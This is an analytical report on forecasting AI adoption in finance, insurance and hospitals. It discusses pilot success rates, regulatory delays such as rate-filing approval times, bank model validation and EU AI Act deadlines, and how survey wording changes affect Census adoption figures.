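A firm needs only one successful pilot to count as an adopter, so a forecaster must also convert success per pilot into adoption per firm. The EIOPA survey recorded 957 uses, an average of about four for each insurer that uses generative AI. If an insurer runs four independent pilots, each with probability s of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)^4.

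| Success rate per pilot | Chance that at least one of four succeeds |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19% |
| 25% | 68% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 75% | Over 99% |

These chances are too high for real insurers, because one old policy system or one cautious legal department can make all four pilots fail. Still, nearly all firms could adopt AI even if half of pilots fail.

### Pilots with known dates

Gartner's 2024 survey of 644 respondents found that projects took an average of eight months to go from prototype to production. That figure leaves out projects that had not yet reached production but eventually would, so the true average is probably longer.

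Banks and insurers seldom publish the dates of both a pilot's start and the launch. Countrywide took two years from starting its mortgage underwriting system to rolling it out, but that includes building the system as well as testing it. Morgan Stanley was already testing an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 with about 300 of its financial advisers in March 2023 and opened it to all its advisers that September, so the move from pilot to full launch took at least six months.

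Morgan Stanley's assistant finds information for employees, and an error reaches a client only if the adviser repeats it. A system that settles claims would need more checks, so six months is nearer the short end of the range. Announced launches also overrepresent quick successes, because firms have little reason to announce a pilot they ended or one that is still running after three years.

A usable record would need four dates for each pilot: when the trial started, when the firm decided to go ahead or stop, when the system was first used on real customers or money, and when it handled most of its intended work. The last two can be years apart. Many car insurers, for example, used credit scores for new customers long before applying them to existing ones.

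### What delays a pilot apart from regulators

Banks and insurers would face many of the same delays even without regulatory supervision, so a forecaster has to identify these ordinary delays before measuring regulatory friction.

Old systems and data can delay the move from pilot to production. A pilot can run on a cleaned-up extract of past claims, but production requires a live connection to the systems that hold policies and payments. A Deloitte survey of thousands of managers worldwide found that pilots fail because infrastructure, integration, security controls and maintenance are far more complex in production (TechCentral.ie, *AI trials flopping due to lack of dedication, says Deloitte*, 2026). Mortgage lenders had the same trouble with automated underwriting in the 1990s. Among 59 North American property and casualty insurers, 42% cited data quality and IT bottlenecks (Rallies, *Advanced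 Analytics Deliver 6-Point Ratio Improvement and 3% Premium Growth for Insurers*).

Buying a new system involves choosing a supplier, checking its security and negotiating a contract. A firm can skip much of this when a supplier adds AI to software the firm already has, which S&P Global gives as one reason generative AI spread so fast. The European insurers tended to buy standard products for general office work, but DLA Piper reports that they preferred to build their own applications on outside models for core processes. Pilots in claims and underwriting are therefore likely to take longer to reach production than the office tools that dominate early adoption figures.

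**Staff.** EIOPA's respondents named the lack of skilled staff as one of their main hurdles. A fifth of S&P Global's respondents said a shortage of cybersecurity skills had caused a project to fail or led their organization to cancel it, and another 32% reported delays, a change of scope or reduced value. Failures and cancellations lower the success rate, while delays lengthen the time to production. Another challenge, named by 28% of respondents, was staff resistance to the tools.

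**Compliance review.** Insurers in the EIOPA survey also named data privacy and security, and possible regulatory compliance problems, as main hurdles. These answers mix supervisors' demands with checks any careful company would make. In S&P Global's survey of all industries, 38% of organizations named data privacy and 38% named security risks as challenges in adopting generative AI. Regulatory friction is only the extra time banks and insurers spend compared with similar firms in lightly regulated industries.

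Checking data availability, compliance and risk early may save time later. In S&P Global's survey, 54% of organizations with below-average failure rates considered data availability when choosing projects, compared with 42% of those with above-average rates. The gap for compliance and risk was also more than ten points. The survey can't show that these checks caused the difference, since careful organizations may also start fewer weak projects. Prioritizing projects that would be quick to deliver was not linked to failure rates.

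None of these surveys measured the delays in months, and a list of common obstacles can't supply them because the steps overlap. A hypothetical insurer might spend four months on procurement, then nine months connecting the system while lawyers carry out a six-month review, and finally three months training staff, for a total of 16 months. Halving the legal review would save no time, because the technical work would still take nine months. Halving the technical work would save only three months, because the project would then have to wait for the review. To estimate how much a rule delays AI, a forecaster needs the start and end dates of every step, including those that regulators never see.

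## How regulation delays, limits or speeds adoption

Regulatory friction can change an adoption curve in three ways. A rule can make every firm wait a fixed time before using a tool. It can lower the hazard rate, so a smaller share of the remaining firms adopts each year, usually because compliance makes some projects too expensive to start. It can also lower the ceiling on adoption by permanently barring some firms or uses.

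The table applies each effect to the logistic curve fitted earlier to small-business credit scoring, where a is −4.48, b is 1.04 and the ceiling is 100%. The effect sizes are invented.

| Year | No rule | One-year delay | Hazard rate cut by a quarter | Ceiling of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 3% | 5% | 4% |
| 4 | 42% | 20% | 20% | 21% |
| 6 | 85% | 67% | 55% | 43% |
| 8 | 98% | 94% | 85% | 49% |
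| 10 | 100% | 99% | 97% | 50% |

If F(t) is the adoption curve without a rule, a one-year delay gives F(t − 1) and halving the ceiling gives 0.5 × F(t). Cutting the hazard rate by a quarter reduces b from 1.04 to 0.78. The delay makes adoption one year late at every stage, while the lag from the lower hazard rate grows from about 1.4 years at 50% to about 2.1 years at 90%.

All three curves are at about 20% in year 4, so adoption data from that stage can't show which effect is present. The wording of the rules and the supervisors' records are better evidence because they show who has to wait, for how long, and which uses the law forbids.

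### Filing a car insurance price

US states differ in when an insurer may begin charging a new price. Under prior approval it must wait for the regulator's agreement. Under a looser system, file and use, it can start once it has filed the price, though the regulator may object later. A new pricing model in a prior-approval state goes through these steps:

1. Actuaries fit the model to past claims, turn it into a set of rating factors, and check the factors against state law. They also have to allow for what Milliman (2024), an actuarial consulting firm, calls "desk drawer rules", which a state's insurance department applies but does not publish.
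2. The insurer files the new prices and the evidence for them, separately in each state.
3. The department reviews the filing and sends questions, known as objections. A filing that overlooks a state requirement attracts more of them, or an outright refusal.
4. The department approves the request, approves a smaller change or refuses. The insurer can also withdraw.
5. The insurer charges the new prices to new customers, and to existing ones as their policies renew. Car policies usually run for six or twelve months, so the last existing customers can be a year behind the first.

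The public record covers the time from filing to approval. Milliman averaged this time, in days, for car insurance filings that states approved between 2019 and June 2024.

| State | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | First half of 2024 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| New Mexico | 44 | 46 | 5 | 6 | 25 |
| New York | 58 | 59 | 107 | 144 | 76 |
| Maryland | 62 | 84 | 106 | 144 | 85 |
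| Colorado | 317 | 590 | 207 | 217 | 367 |
| All states | 51 | 75 | 64 | 65 | 60 |

A 60-day wait is short compared with the years that adoption takes. It would lower the year 4 figure in the first table from 42% to 38%, while a wait as long as Colorado's would lower it to 20%.

The averages are a rough guide to approval times for AI models. They cover all rate filings, including ordinary price changes, and a regulator may need longer to review an unfamiliar model. They also leave out filings that insurers withdrew or that were still pending, which is another case of censoring. Milliman grouped filings by year of approval, so a state looks slowest in the year it clears a backlog of old filings. This may explain part of Colorado's 590-day average in 2021.

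Regulators are taking longer to review insurance filings. In Insurance Research Council's *Rate Regulation in Personal Auto Insurance*, the average wait for car insurance filings rises from 39 days in 2010 to 54 in 2023, while the number of filings stays at about 10,200 a year. The share of filings approved for less than the insurer requested rose from 17% to 27%. The council has ties to the insurance industry, which wants faster approvals, but Milliman's figures for 2019 to 2024 also show waits rising. Milliman's average for 2023 is ten days longer than the council's, perhaps in part because it includes motorcycles and recreational vehicles. For home insurance, Insurance Research Council's *Regulatory Delays and Disparities Challenge the Homeowners Insurance Market* (2025) reports a substantial increase in waits between 2010 and 2024. Milliman found an average of 64 days, ranging from 14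 in South Dakota to 123 in Florida among the states it listed.

Prior approval delays AI's spread across insurance policies much more than it delays growth in the number of insurers using it. Suppose an insurer files the same model on the same day in the twelve states for which Milliman gives car insurance figures, and each state takes its average time. Wisconsin approves on day 3, which makes the insurer an adopter. Five states have approved by day 60 and eleven by day 95, but Colorado doesn't approve until day 367. Milliman advises insurers in a hurry to file in the fast states first, gather claims data there, and refine the product before trying the stricter states. Insurers that do this count as adopters almost at once but take years to cover the country.

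Insurers face this wait again each time they revise a model, because the revision needs a new filing. An insurer that waits for one decision before filing the next version could replace its prices about six times a year at the average review speed, but less than once a year at Colorado's. Prior approval therefore suits a linear model that actuaries update every year or two better than a machine-learning model that a vendor retrains every quarter.

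### Validating a bank's credit model

An American bank can use a new lending model without a supervisor's permission. It checks the model itself, and examiners can review those checks afterwards. From April 2011, the main guidance on these checks was a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on April 17, 2026, with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

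Under the new guidance, a bank's developers first state what the model is for, then choose data and methods to suit that purpose. They test the model on cases not used to build it, often including cases from a later period. Validators then assess the model's design and assumptions and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. They need enough independence to be objective and enough standing to force changes. The bank also documents the model, enters it in an inventory and monitors it while it is in use. The bank must validate a vendor's model too, even if the vendor withholds the code and training data.

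Banks generally validate a model before using it, but a bank with an urgent business need can launch first and limit or closely monitor the model until it is validated. Validation therefore delays adoption, for a time the bank largely controls. The guidance doesn't specify the length of the delay, and no standard data series records it. A forecaster would have to calculate it from banks' own model inventories, as the time between the end of development and approval for use.

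Some checks can't be finished before launch. If a model predicts which borrowers will default within two years, the bank can test it on old loans immediately but must wait two years to learn how the loans the model approved turn out. The bank might therefore use the model for a small share of applications at first and expand only as results come in, so it would count as an adopter long before the model decides most of its loans.

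SR 26-2 loosened the regime. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor control of models. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. How much checking a model needs depends on how much business it affects and what the bank uses it for.

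The SR 26-2 guidance on model risk management excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them new and fast-changing. It still covers a conventional machine-learning credit score, but a bank must decide for itself how to control a chatbot that discusses loans. The exclusion could speed up adoption of generative AI by removing a set of expected checks, or slow it down if cautious banks wait for guidance on what examiners will accept. The agencies plan to ask the industry for information on generative and agentic AI, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). Validation times from before April 2026, if a researcher could collect them, would give a base rate for stricter expectations than those that now apply.

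Lenders also have to explain refusals. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. This duty applies to lenders of every size and to every kind of model, including those that SR 26-2 leaves out.

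With a traditional scorecard, a lender's reasons for refusing credit come from the points the applicant lost. In an invented example, an applicant gets 15 of 60 points for payment history, 40 of 50 for unused credit and 20 of 30 for the age of the accounts. The applicant loses the most points, 45, on payment history, so the letter lists that reason first. A neural network has no such points, because the effect of one factor depends on the others. Lenders can estimate each factor's contribution with a technique such as SHAP, which averages the change in the score from adding that factor over every order in which the factors could be added. Different techniques can rank the reasons differently, so validators have to test the explanations as well as the predictions. Alternatively, developers can restrict the model so that, for example, a missed payment never raises a score. This makes the model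 easier to explain but may make it somewhat less accurate.

Because the duty covers only refusals, a lender can let a model approve the clear cases and send the rest to a person. Health insurers report a similar split in prior authorization, where a doctor needs the insurer's agreement before giving a treatment. In the NAIC's survey of 93 health insurers, 52 reported AI for approving these requests in individual plans, and only nine for denying them. Forecasts of automated decisions should use separate adoption curves for approvals and refusals.

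### When the EU's high-risk duties apply

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lists some high-risk uses of AI in Annex III. They include assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The list does not include car or home insurance pricing, and it exempts systems that detect financial fraud. A high-risk system needs risk management, good-quality data, documentation, automatic logs and human oversight. Banks and insurers that use one for the listed purposes must also assess its effect on people's fundamental rights before they start.

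These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay as part of a package to simplify digital law (Euronews, 2025). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) enacted the delay and took effect on July 27, six days before the original deadline. The high-risk duties for credit scoring and for life and health insurance now apply from December 2, 2027, sixteen months later than planned. A later date, August 2, 2028, applies only to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. The amending regulation did not change the list in Annex III.

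The lawmakers said they delayed the rules because the technical standards that companies would follow to comply were late, as were the national bodies meant to oversee them, which made compliance a heavier burden than expected. A forecaster who in 2025 had treated August 2026 as a fixed date would have been wrong for reasons unrelated to banks or their models. A prudent forecast would give some probability to a further delay.

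The treatment of existing systems may matter more than the date the duties take effect. A system already in use before December 2, 2027 comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly after that day. An insurer that launches a life insurance pricing model in November 2027 can keep using it without meeting the high-risk duties, while one that launches the same model a month later must meet them. This gives firms a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes. If many do, adoption will jump in 2027 and fall in 2028, and a curve fitted to data through the end of 2027 will overestimate later adoption.

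The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of credit models assess their own compliance, so a European bank would not have to wait for a regulator's review as an American insurer with a price filing does. How long compliance delays adoption will depend mostly on how much documentation a firm already has. Banks probably have more than most firms because they have long experience of validating models.

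### What the NAIC surveys count

Like the 88% for car insurers, the headline totals of the NAIC's three later surveys count insurers that plan to use AI or are exploring it, as well as those already using it. Cole and colleagues compiled the breakdown by function below, except for the health total and the line on linear models. Those two come from *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, a memo by Humphreys (2025), the regulator who led the latest survey.

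| | Car | Home | Life | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of survey | 2021 | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Insurers that answered | 193 | 194 | 161 | 93 |
| Linear models counted as AI | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Using, planning or exploring any AI | 88% | 70% | 58% | 92% |
| In claims | 80% | 60% | — | 54% |
| In fraud detection | 58% | 55% | — | 65% |
| In marketing | 53% | 53% | — | 57% |
| In pricing | 40% | 46% | — | 63% |
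| In underwriting | 31% | 62% | — | — |

The life column has dashes because the published counts are inconsistent. They include 128 life insurers under marketing and 121 under underwriting, but only 94 life insurers reported using, planning or exploring any AI.

Because the surveys use different definitions, some gaps look smaller than they are and others look larger. Life insurers come last even though their survey counted linear models, which the car survey, two years earlier, did not. On a common definition and date, the gap between car and life insurers would probably exceed 30 points. Linear models may account for much of health insurers' 92%, so that figure can't be compared with the 70% for home insurers. The health figures are also older than their label suggests. Insurers answered between November 2024 and January 2025, according to NAIC (2025), so the figures describe the industry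 nearly two years ago.

The memo by Humphreys adds a figure for AI in production in each of ten areas of a health insurer's work.

| Area | In production |
|---|---|
| Strategic operations, such as contracts with medical providers | 79% |
| Managing the use and quality of care | 70% |
| Detecting fraud | 70% |
| Sales and marketing | 70% |
| Deciding claims | 62% |
| Processing data | 60% |
| Risk adjustment | 50% |
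| Managing risk, for example with wellness programs | 41% |
| Pricing and plan design | 37% |
| Prior authorization | 29% |

These figures are most likely the shares of insurers' reported AI uses in each area that had reached production, 70% for fraud detection and 29% for prior authorization. If so, they measure how far projects in each area have come, not how many insurers have adopted AI. They can't be shares of the 93 insurers, because Cole and colleagues found that only 65% of the insurers used, planned or were exploring AI for fraud detection, which is less than the 70% given for production. The same is true of sales and marketing, where 57% used, planned or were exploring AI and the production figure is 70%. Humphreys describes the figures as percentages among the models that insurers had implemented.

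The 37% for pricing and plan design seems to contradict another finding in the same memo, that no company had put AI models into production to calculate rating factors, the numbers an insurer uses to raise or lower a premium for characteristics such as age or place. Humphreys does not reconcile the two. Both can be true if the live models in that area do other work, such as designing plans for particular groups of patients. Companies may also have interpreted the two questions differently, especially on whether to include linear models. For a forecast of AI that sets health insurance prices, it is safer to start from zero than from 37%.

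### Whether regulation explains the gap between functions

Regulators watch prior authorization and pricing closely, and AI adoption in both lags behind fraud detection. Regulation could be the cause, but the functions differ in other ways that would produce the same ranking.

Fraud detection suits machine learning well. An insurer has years of claims to learn from, the results are easy to value in money, and a false alarm usually means an investigator reviews a claim unnecessarily. Prior authorization often requires reading clinical notes, and insurers' examples of AI there include checking whether records are complete and extracting information from scanned documents. Software did this work poorly until language models improved, only shortly before the survey. Forecasters would expect the gap to last if they attributed all of it to regulation, but to close quickly if they attributed it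 to the technology.

Health insurance pricing allows a partial test of whether regulation keeps AI out of rating factors, because the rules differ between customers. Since 2014, federal law has let insurers vary premiums for individuals and small employers only by age, tobacco use, place and family size. Insurers have more freedom with large employers and can consider a group's past claims. If the federal limits were what kept AI out, it should have appeared first in large-group pricing. Thirteen insurers were using, planning or exploring AI for claims-history factors in large groups, but none had it in production there either. The limits therefore can't be the whole explanation, although fear of discrimination claims, also a form of regulatory friction, may have held large-group insurers back.

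Insurers with no plans to use AI mostly gave reasons other than regulation. Among the seven health insurers in this group, the most common reason was the lack of a compelling business case, followed by a shortage of resources and expertise, old systems, and risk that didn't fit the company's strategy. Car and life insurers gave broadly similar answers. According to Cole and colleagues, only home insurers cited waiting for regulatory guidance as a notable reason. But the NAIC put this question only to companies with no AI plans, so the answers would leave out an insurer that uses AI to detect fraud but avoids it in pricing because of the regulator.

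The best evidence would come from comparing the same task under different rules. California's 2024 act on medical necessity allows one such comparison because many other states have no such rule. The act took effect in January 2025, just as the health survey closed, so the survey's 29% figure for prior authorization mostly predates it. Repeating the survey with answers broken down by state could show how much the act changed.

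### How supervisors are asking about AI

In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin, a text that each state's regulator can issue to its insurers. It calls for insurers to have a written program for their AI systems, covering uses from product design to fraud detection, with senior managers who answer to the board. Insurers should keep records of their models, including those they buy, and expect examiners to ask for the records. The bulletin does not require particular tests or ban any uses. Cole and colleagues counted 24 adoptions by August 2025, including the District of Columbia's. Fifteen of these came in the first half of 2024. The NAIC's figure of nearly 30 in May 2025 probably includes places with their own rules, such as New York and Colorado.

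Colorado goes further than the bulletin. Its 2023 regulation requires life insurers to check whether outside consumer data and the models that use it lead to unfair racial discrimination, and to correct any they find. The state extended the requirement to car and health insurers from October 2025.

The bulletin could speed or slow adoption. Its paperwork should lower the hazard rate a little, but it also answers some of the questions that home insurers said they were waiting on. The extra paperwork may be slight for large firms, since nearly 92% of the health insurers already had governance principles modeled on the NAIC's. Fewer had put them into practice. Of the 84 that answered, 63 tested their algorithms' results for bias and 53 documented unfair discrimination. If examiners begin to insist on such tests, insurers that don't yet run them will have work to do before their next launch.

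Insurance examiners are preparing to use a set of questions, now called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, that twelve states have been testing. States have used the supplement in examinations of insurers' conduct and finances and in more general inquiries, according to NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026). Insurers' trade groups heavily criticized the project before it started (Hilton, 2025, *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*). Regulators planned two rounds of public comment before considering a seventh draft, according to PYMNTS.

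The revised version asks insurers for a list of their models and the type of each. According to NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a summary of the changes, insurers report models that directly affect consumers separately from those that could have a material effect on finances. Regulators can limit their questions to models above a chosen level of importance, and can stop early if an insurer uses only linear models. Further questions cover how the insurer explains its models and how it oversees those from outside suppliers. Only 10% of health insurers' models were developed entirely in-house, so the questions about suppliers apply to most of them.

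A dated list of models sorted by their effect on consumers would be far more useful to forecasters than anything in the earlier surveys. However, the pilot will not produce an industry average, because the states chose which companies to question. If they picked the companies that use the most AI, the results will overstate adoption. The results might also be hard to compare over time if each state sets its own threshold.

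California's insurance department, which already bars credit-based scores in car insurance pricing, began a survey in November 2026 on how insurers use AI, who oversees it, what they buy from vendors and how it affects their operations. Answers are due on December 30, after a public workshop on December 15, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). The department will use the information to decide whether it needs new safeguards, standards or guidance. California has nearly 12% of the US population, so a strict rule there could lower the national ceiling for a technique by more than ten percentage points, measured by policies. A forecast made before the department decides should assign a probability to such a rule and calculate adoption under both ceilings.

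### A technique that regulators stopped

In insurance, price optimization means setting a customer's price partly by how likely that customer is to accept an increase. Suppose two drivers each cost an insurer $900 a year and each has a 90% chance of renewing at $1,000, for an expected profit of $90 per driver. The first driver rarely compares prices and still has an 88% chance of renewing at $1,060, which raises the expected profit to $141. The second shops around, so at $1,060 the chance of renewing falls to 50% and the expected profit to $80. The insurer therefore does best by raising only the first driver's price, although the two are equally risky.

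Price optimization software was already spreading among car insurers when regulators noticed it. In a 2013 survey by Earnix, which sells the software, about a quarter of North American car insurers reported optimizing their prices, including 45% of the largest insurers. Maryland's regulator declared the practice unfairly discriminatory in October 2014. California's did the same in February 2015 and gave insurers six months to remove its effects from their rates. By the end of 2015, more than a dozen states had restricted it. Regulators moved quickly because state law already required premiums to reflect expected costs and not discriminate unfairly, so they could issue a bulletin and start rejecting filings without waiting for new laws.

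An S-curve can only rise or level off, so no curve fitted to the data up to 2013 could have described what happened next. To allow for a ban, a forecaster can multiply the curve by the share of the market where the technique is still legal:

share of policies = F(t) × (1 − share of policies in states that ban it)

The second factor drops in steps as states act. States also placed a series of restrictions on insurance scores, but most large insurers were using them by then, and only a few states banned them outright. Perhaps a quarter of insurers were using price optimization when the first state acted against it, and it had fewer defenders. Two cases are too few to prove that a widespread technique is harder to ban, but AI pricing is at an early stage, which makes it more like price optimization in 2013 than insurance scores in 2002.

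It is unclear how completely the practice stopped, because no later survey included the same question. Regulators also found the practice hard to define, because actuaries have always used judgment to set final prices somewhere between the current rate and the one their models indicate. The NAIC's 2015 white paper therefore listed unacceptable practices, such as raising a price because a customer seems unlikely to shop around. In January 2022, Britain's financial regulator began requiring home and car insurers to offer renewing customers a price no higher than they would offer an equivalent new customer. This kind of rule restricts prices but lets insurers keep their pricing software, so the number of firms that own such software could keep rising after the practice has ended.

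### Public money and hospital records

Governments can also speed adoption, and the clearest record of this comes from American hospitals. The HITECH Act, enacted in February 2009, offered payments from 2011 to hospitals that used certified electronic health record systems for specified tasks, such as sending prescriptions electronically. From fiscal year 2015, hospitals that did not do this faced lower payments from Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people.

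The Department of Health and Human Services tracked the share of general hospitals with at least a basic electronic record, one that provides core functions such as medication lists and doctors' notes in at least one part of the hospital. The hazard rates are calculated the same way as those for small-business credit scoring.

| Year | Share of hospitals | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 9% | — |
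| 2009 | 12% | 3% |
| 2010 | 16% | 4% |
| 2011 | 28% | 14% |
| 2012 | 44% | 23% |
| 2013 | 59% | 27% |
| 2014 | 76% | 40% |
| 2015 | 84% | 34% |

The hazard rate, meaning the rate at which hospitals without the technology adopted it, more than tripled in the year the payments began. The technology had long been on sale, but at the earlier pace it would have taken decades to reach most hospitals.

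The payments explain only part of the later growth. A 2017 study in *Health Affairs* by Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared eligible hospitals with those the program left out, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. After payments began, annual growth in adoption rose from 3.2 to 14.2 percentage points among eligible hospitals and from 0.1 to 3.3 points among the others. The difference between these increases suggests that the program added about eight points a year, or 40 of the 68 points gained between 2010 and 2015.

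This estimate may overstate the program's effect. Adoption along an S-curve grows slowest at the start, and the ineligible hospitals were further behind, so adoption at eligible hospitals might have sped up more even without the payments. The ineligible psychiatric hospitals also had less use for some of the functions. However, adoption jumped in the first year of payments rather than rising gradually, which supports the estimate.

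To qualify for the federal payments, a hospital had to use the system for the listed tasks, not just buy it, which made it harder to collect money for unused software. Mortgage buyers had similar leverage over lenders when they made automated underwriting a practical condition of selling loans. American banks and insurers have had no comparable federal payments for adopting AI, so a forecaster who includes hospitals' adoption of electronic records in the reference class should use the pace before 2011, or subtract the program's estimated effect from the years after it.

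## What current surveys say about AI use in finance

A forecast also needs a starting level, and recent surveys give very different ones. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three US surveys from late 2025.

| Survey | Who answered | Use counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey | About 20,000 businesses every two weeks | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 18% of firms |
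| Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty | 1,032 executives | Any of seven AI technologies | Firms employing 78% of workers |
| Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty | 1,032 executives | Large language models | Firms employing 54% of workers |
| Real-Time Population Survey | 5,000 to 6,000 people | Generative AI for their job | 41% of workers |

These figures can all be right at once. Suppose an economy has one firm with 1,000 employees and nine firms with ten each. Only the big firm uses AI, and 300 of its employees use it themselves. Then 10% of firms use AI, 92% of workers work for a firm that uses it, and 28% of workers use it themselves.

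### Where the gaps come from

The second figure in that example is an employment-weighted share, which counts each firm in proportion to its staff. Weighting matters a great deal in the United States because about 57% of firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with 250 or more employ 56% of workers. These large firms made up 2.2% of respondents to the Census survey and 27% of respondents to the executive survey.

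Weighting alone explains less of the difference between the survey results than Allen's explanation suggests. Allen thought the results differ probably mainly because the surveys used different samples and counted different units. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, applied both counts to the same Census answers from November 2025 to January 2026 and found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment. Weighting therefore accounts for 14 of the 60 points between 18% and 78%. The other 46 points must come from the question, the people who answered it, and how each survey recruited them.

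The surveys use quite different questions. The Census Bureau asks whether the business used AI in the last two weeks and gives a few examples. The Atlanta Fed shows executives a list of seven technologies, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing with machine learning, and counts a firm that uses any of them. A bank that has screened card payments with a neural network since the 1990s would count even if it had bought nothing new. The 24-point gap between 78% and 54% is the share of workers at firms that use something on the list but not language models.

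Allen suggests that Census respondents may also apply a stricter definition of AI use. The Bureau originally designed its question to capture substantial use, and businesses that received the narrower version a few months earlier may still not count an employee who drafts emails with a chatbot.

Executives probably know more than the average Census respondent about what their firm uses. But only about 10 to 11% of businesses answered "do not know" in the last four Census surveys of 2025, too few to explain the gap. Executives may also feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. Allen raises this possibility but does not measure its size.

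The worker survey has a different weakness, since its 41% includes people who use generative AI only occasionally. In the same survey, 35% had used it at work in the previous week and 12% every day. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* gives a newer figure of 45% for use on the job. Managers do not use AI much more. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. They found that 69% of firms used AI and more than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly, for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

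Finance ranks near the top in both the Census and worker surveys. About 30% of finance and insurance firms used AI at the end of 2025, and 63% of the sector's workers used generative AI for their jobs. A forecaster who mistook the worker figure for the share of firms would start with an estimate more than twice as high as it should be.

### How the Census survey works

The Census figures have the longest regular record. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million employers every year and divides it into six panels. The Bureau surveys one panel of about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, so each panel's turn comes every twelve weeks. Participation is voluntary, and roughly one business in ten responds.

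The Bureau adjusts the results for differences in response rates by state, sector and size. Its largest size class for this adjustment is 20 or more employees, so a regional insurance broker with 25 people is in the same class as a national bank. If big firms in that class respond less often than small ones, the adjustment won't correct for it. It also can't correct for businesses that respond because they are interested in AI.

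For banks and insurers, the treatment of diversified companies matters more. A business that operates in more than one sector is counted in the national total but left out of every sector's rate, so a bank with a separate software or property business could be missing from the finance rate. These companies are often large, and large companies use more AI, so the finance rate probably understates use a little.

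The survey's finance sector includes insurance agencies, brokers and small lenders as well as banks and insurers, but it excludes investment funds, trusts and the central bank. The published rate gives a two-person agency the same weight as an insurer with 50,000 employees. The count of banks offering internet banking in 1999 was misleading for the same reason.

### The break in November 2025

Until autumn 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". From November 17 it asked whether the business used AI in "any of its business functions". An insurer that used AI only to write job advertisements could reasonably have answered no to the first question and yes to the second.

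*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reported that the AI use rate for all firms rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 under the old survey wording. The first survey with the new wording gave 17.3%. The core series has no period in which the two questions overlap, because a government shutdown stopped data collection from October 1 to November 13.

The table shows the size of the jump. The old sector figures are calculated from the changes Allen reports, and those for large firms come from Willison (2026), *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

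| Group | Old wording, autumn 2025 | New wording, winter 2025–26 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 10% | 18% | 1.9 |
| Professional services | 23% | 33% | 1.5 |
| Finance and insurance | 17% | 30% | 1.8 |
| Manufacturing | 5% | 12% | 2.6 |
| Firms with 250 or more employees | 12% | 30% | 2.5 |

Real growth explains little of this. Finance had been adding about nine points a year, so it would have added two or three points over the gap, but the reported rate rose by 13. The ratios also vary too much for a forecaster to join the two series by multiplying the old one by a constant.

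Fitting one curve across the break roughly doubles the apparent speed of adoption. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the speed b is 0.56 for the rise from 5.7% to 9.6% in the year to September 2025, and 0.50 for the rise from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. At those speeds, adoption takes eight or nine years to go from 10% to 90%. A single curve from 9.6% in September 2025 to 24.6% in October 2026 has a speed of about 1.1, which shortens that time to about four years.

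Percentage points are also a poor way to compare the two series. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, fitted straight lines to the old series alone and found that growth picked up from 1.2 to 4.4 points a year around August 2024. Under the new wording, the adoption rate has risen by about eight points a year. The logistic speed has barely changed, so the larger rise is not a second acceleration. It occurs because the broader question starts from a higher level, where the same speed produces more points.

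The Bureau changed the wording again on October 19, 2026, to comply with an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this was formerly called AI. Willison notes that the examples also changed, from techniques such as machine learning to business uses such as forecasting, pricing and customer service. The effect looks small so far. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports use by 24.6% of all firms in the last survey with the old term, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the first two with the new one. Not every panel has seen the new wording yet, so it is too early to treat the series as continuous.

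### Finance and insurance since the break

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 33.9% of finance and insurance firms were using AI in early May, compared with 19.8% of all firms. Of the sectors the Bureau singled out, only information, which includes software and media companies, had a higher rate, at 39.7%. About 39% of finance and insurance firms expected to be using AI within six months.

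The change from 30% to 33.9% is weak evidence of growth. Allen's 30% is an average of four surveys, while the 33.9% comes from one, and the Bureau found no statistically significant change in the sector since December. Single-survey estimates for a sector fluctuate. In health care and social assistance, the rate fell from 21.6% to 18.6%, then rose to 21.8%, within four weeks in early 2026, with no change in the question.

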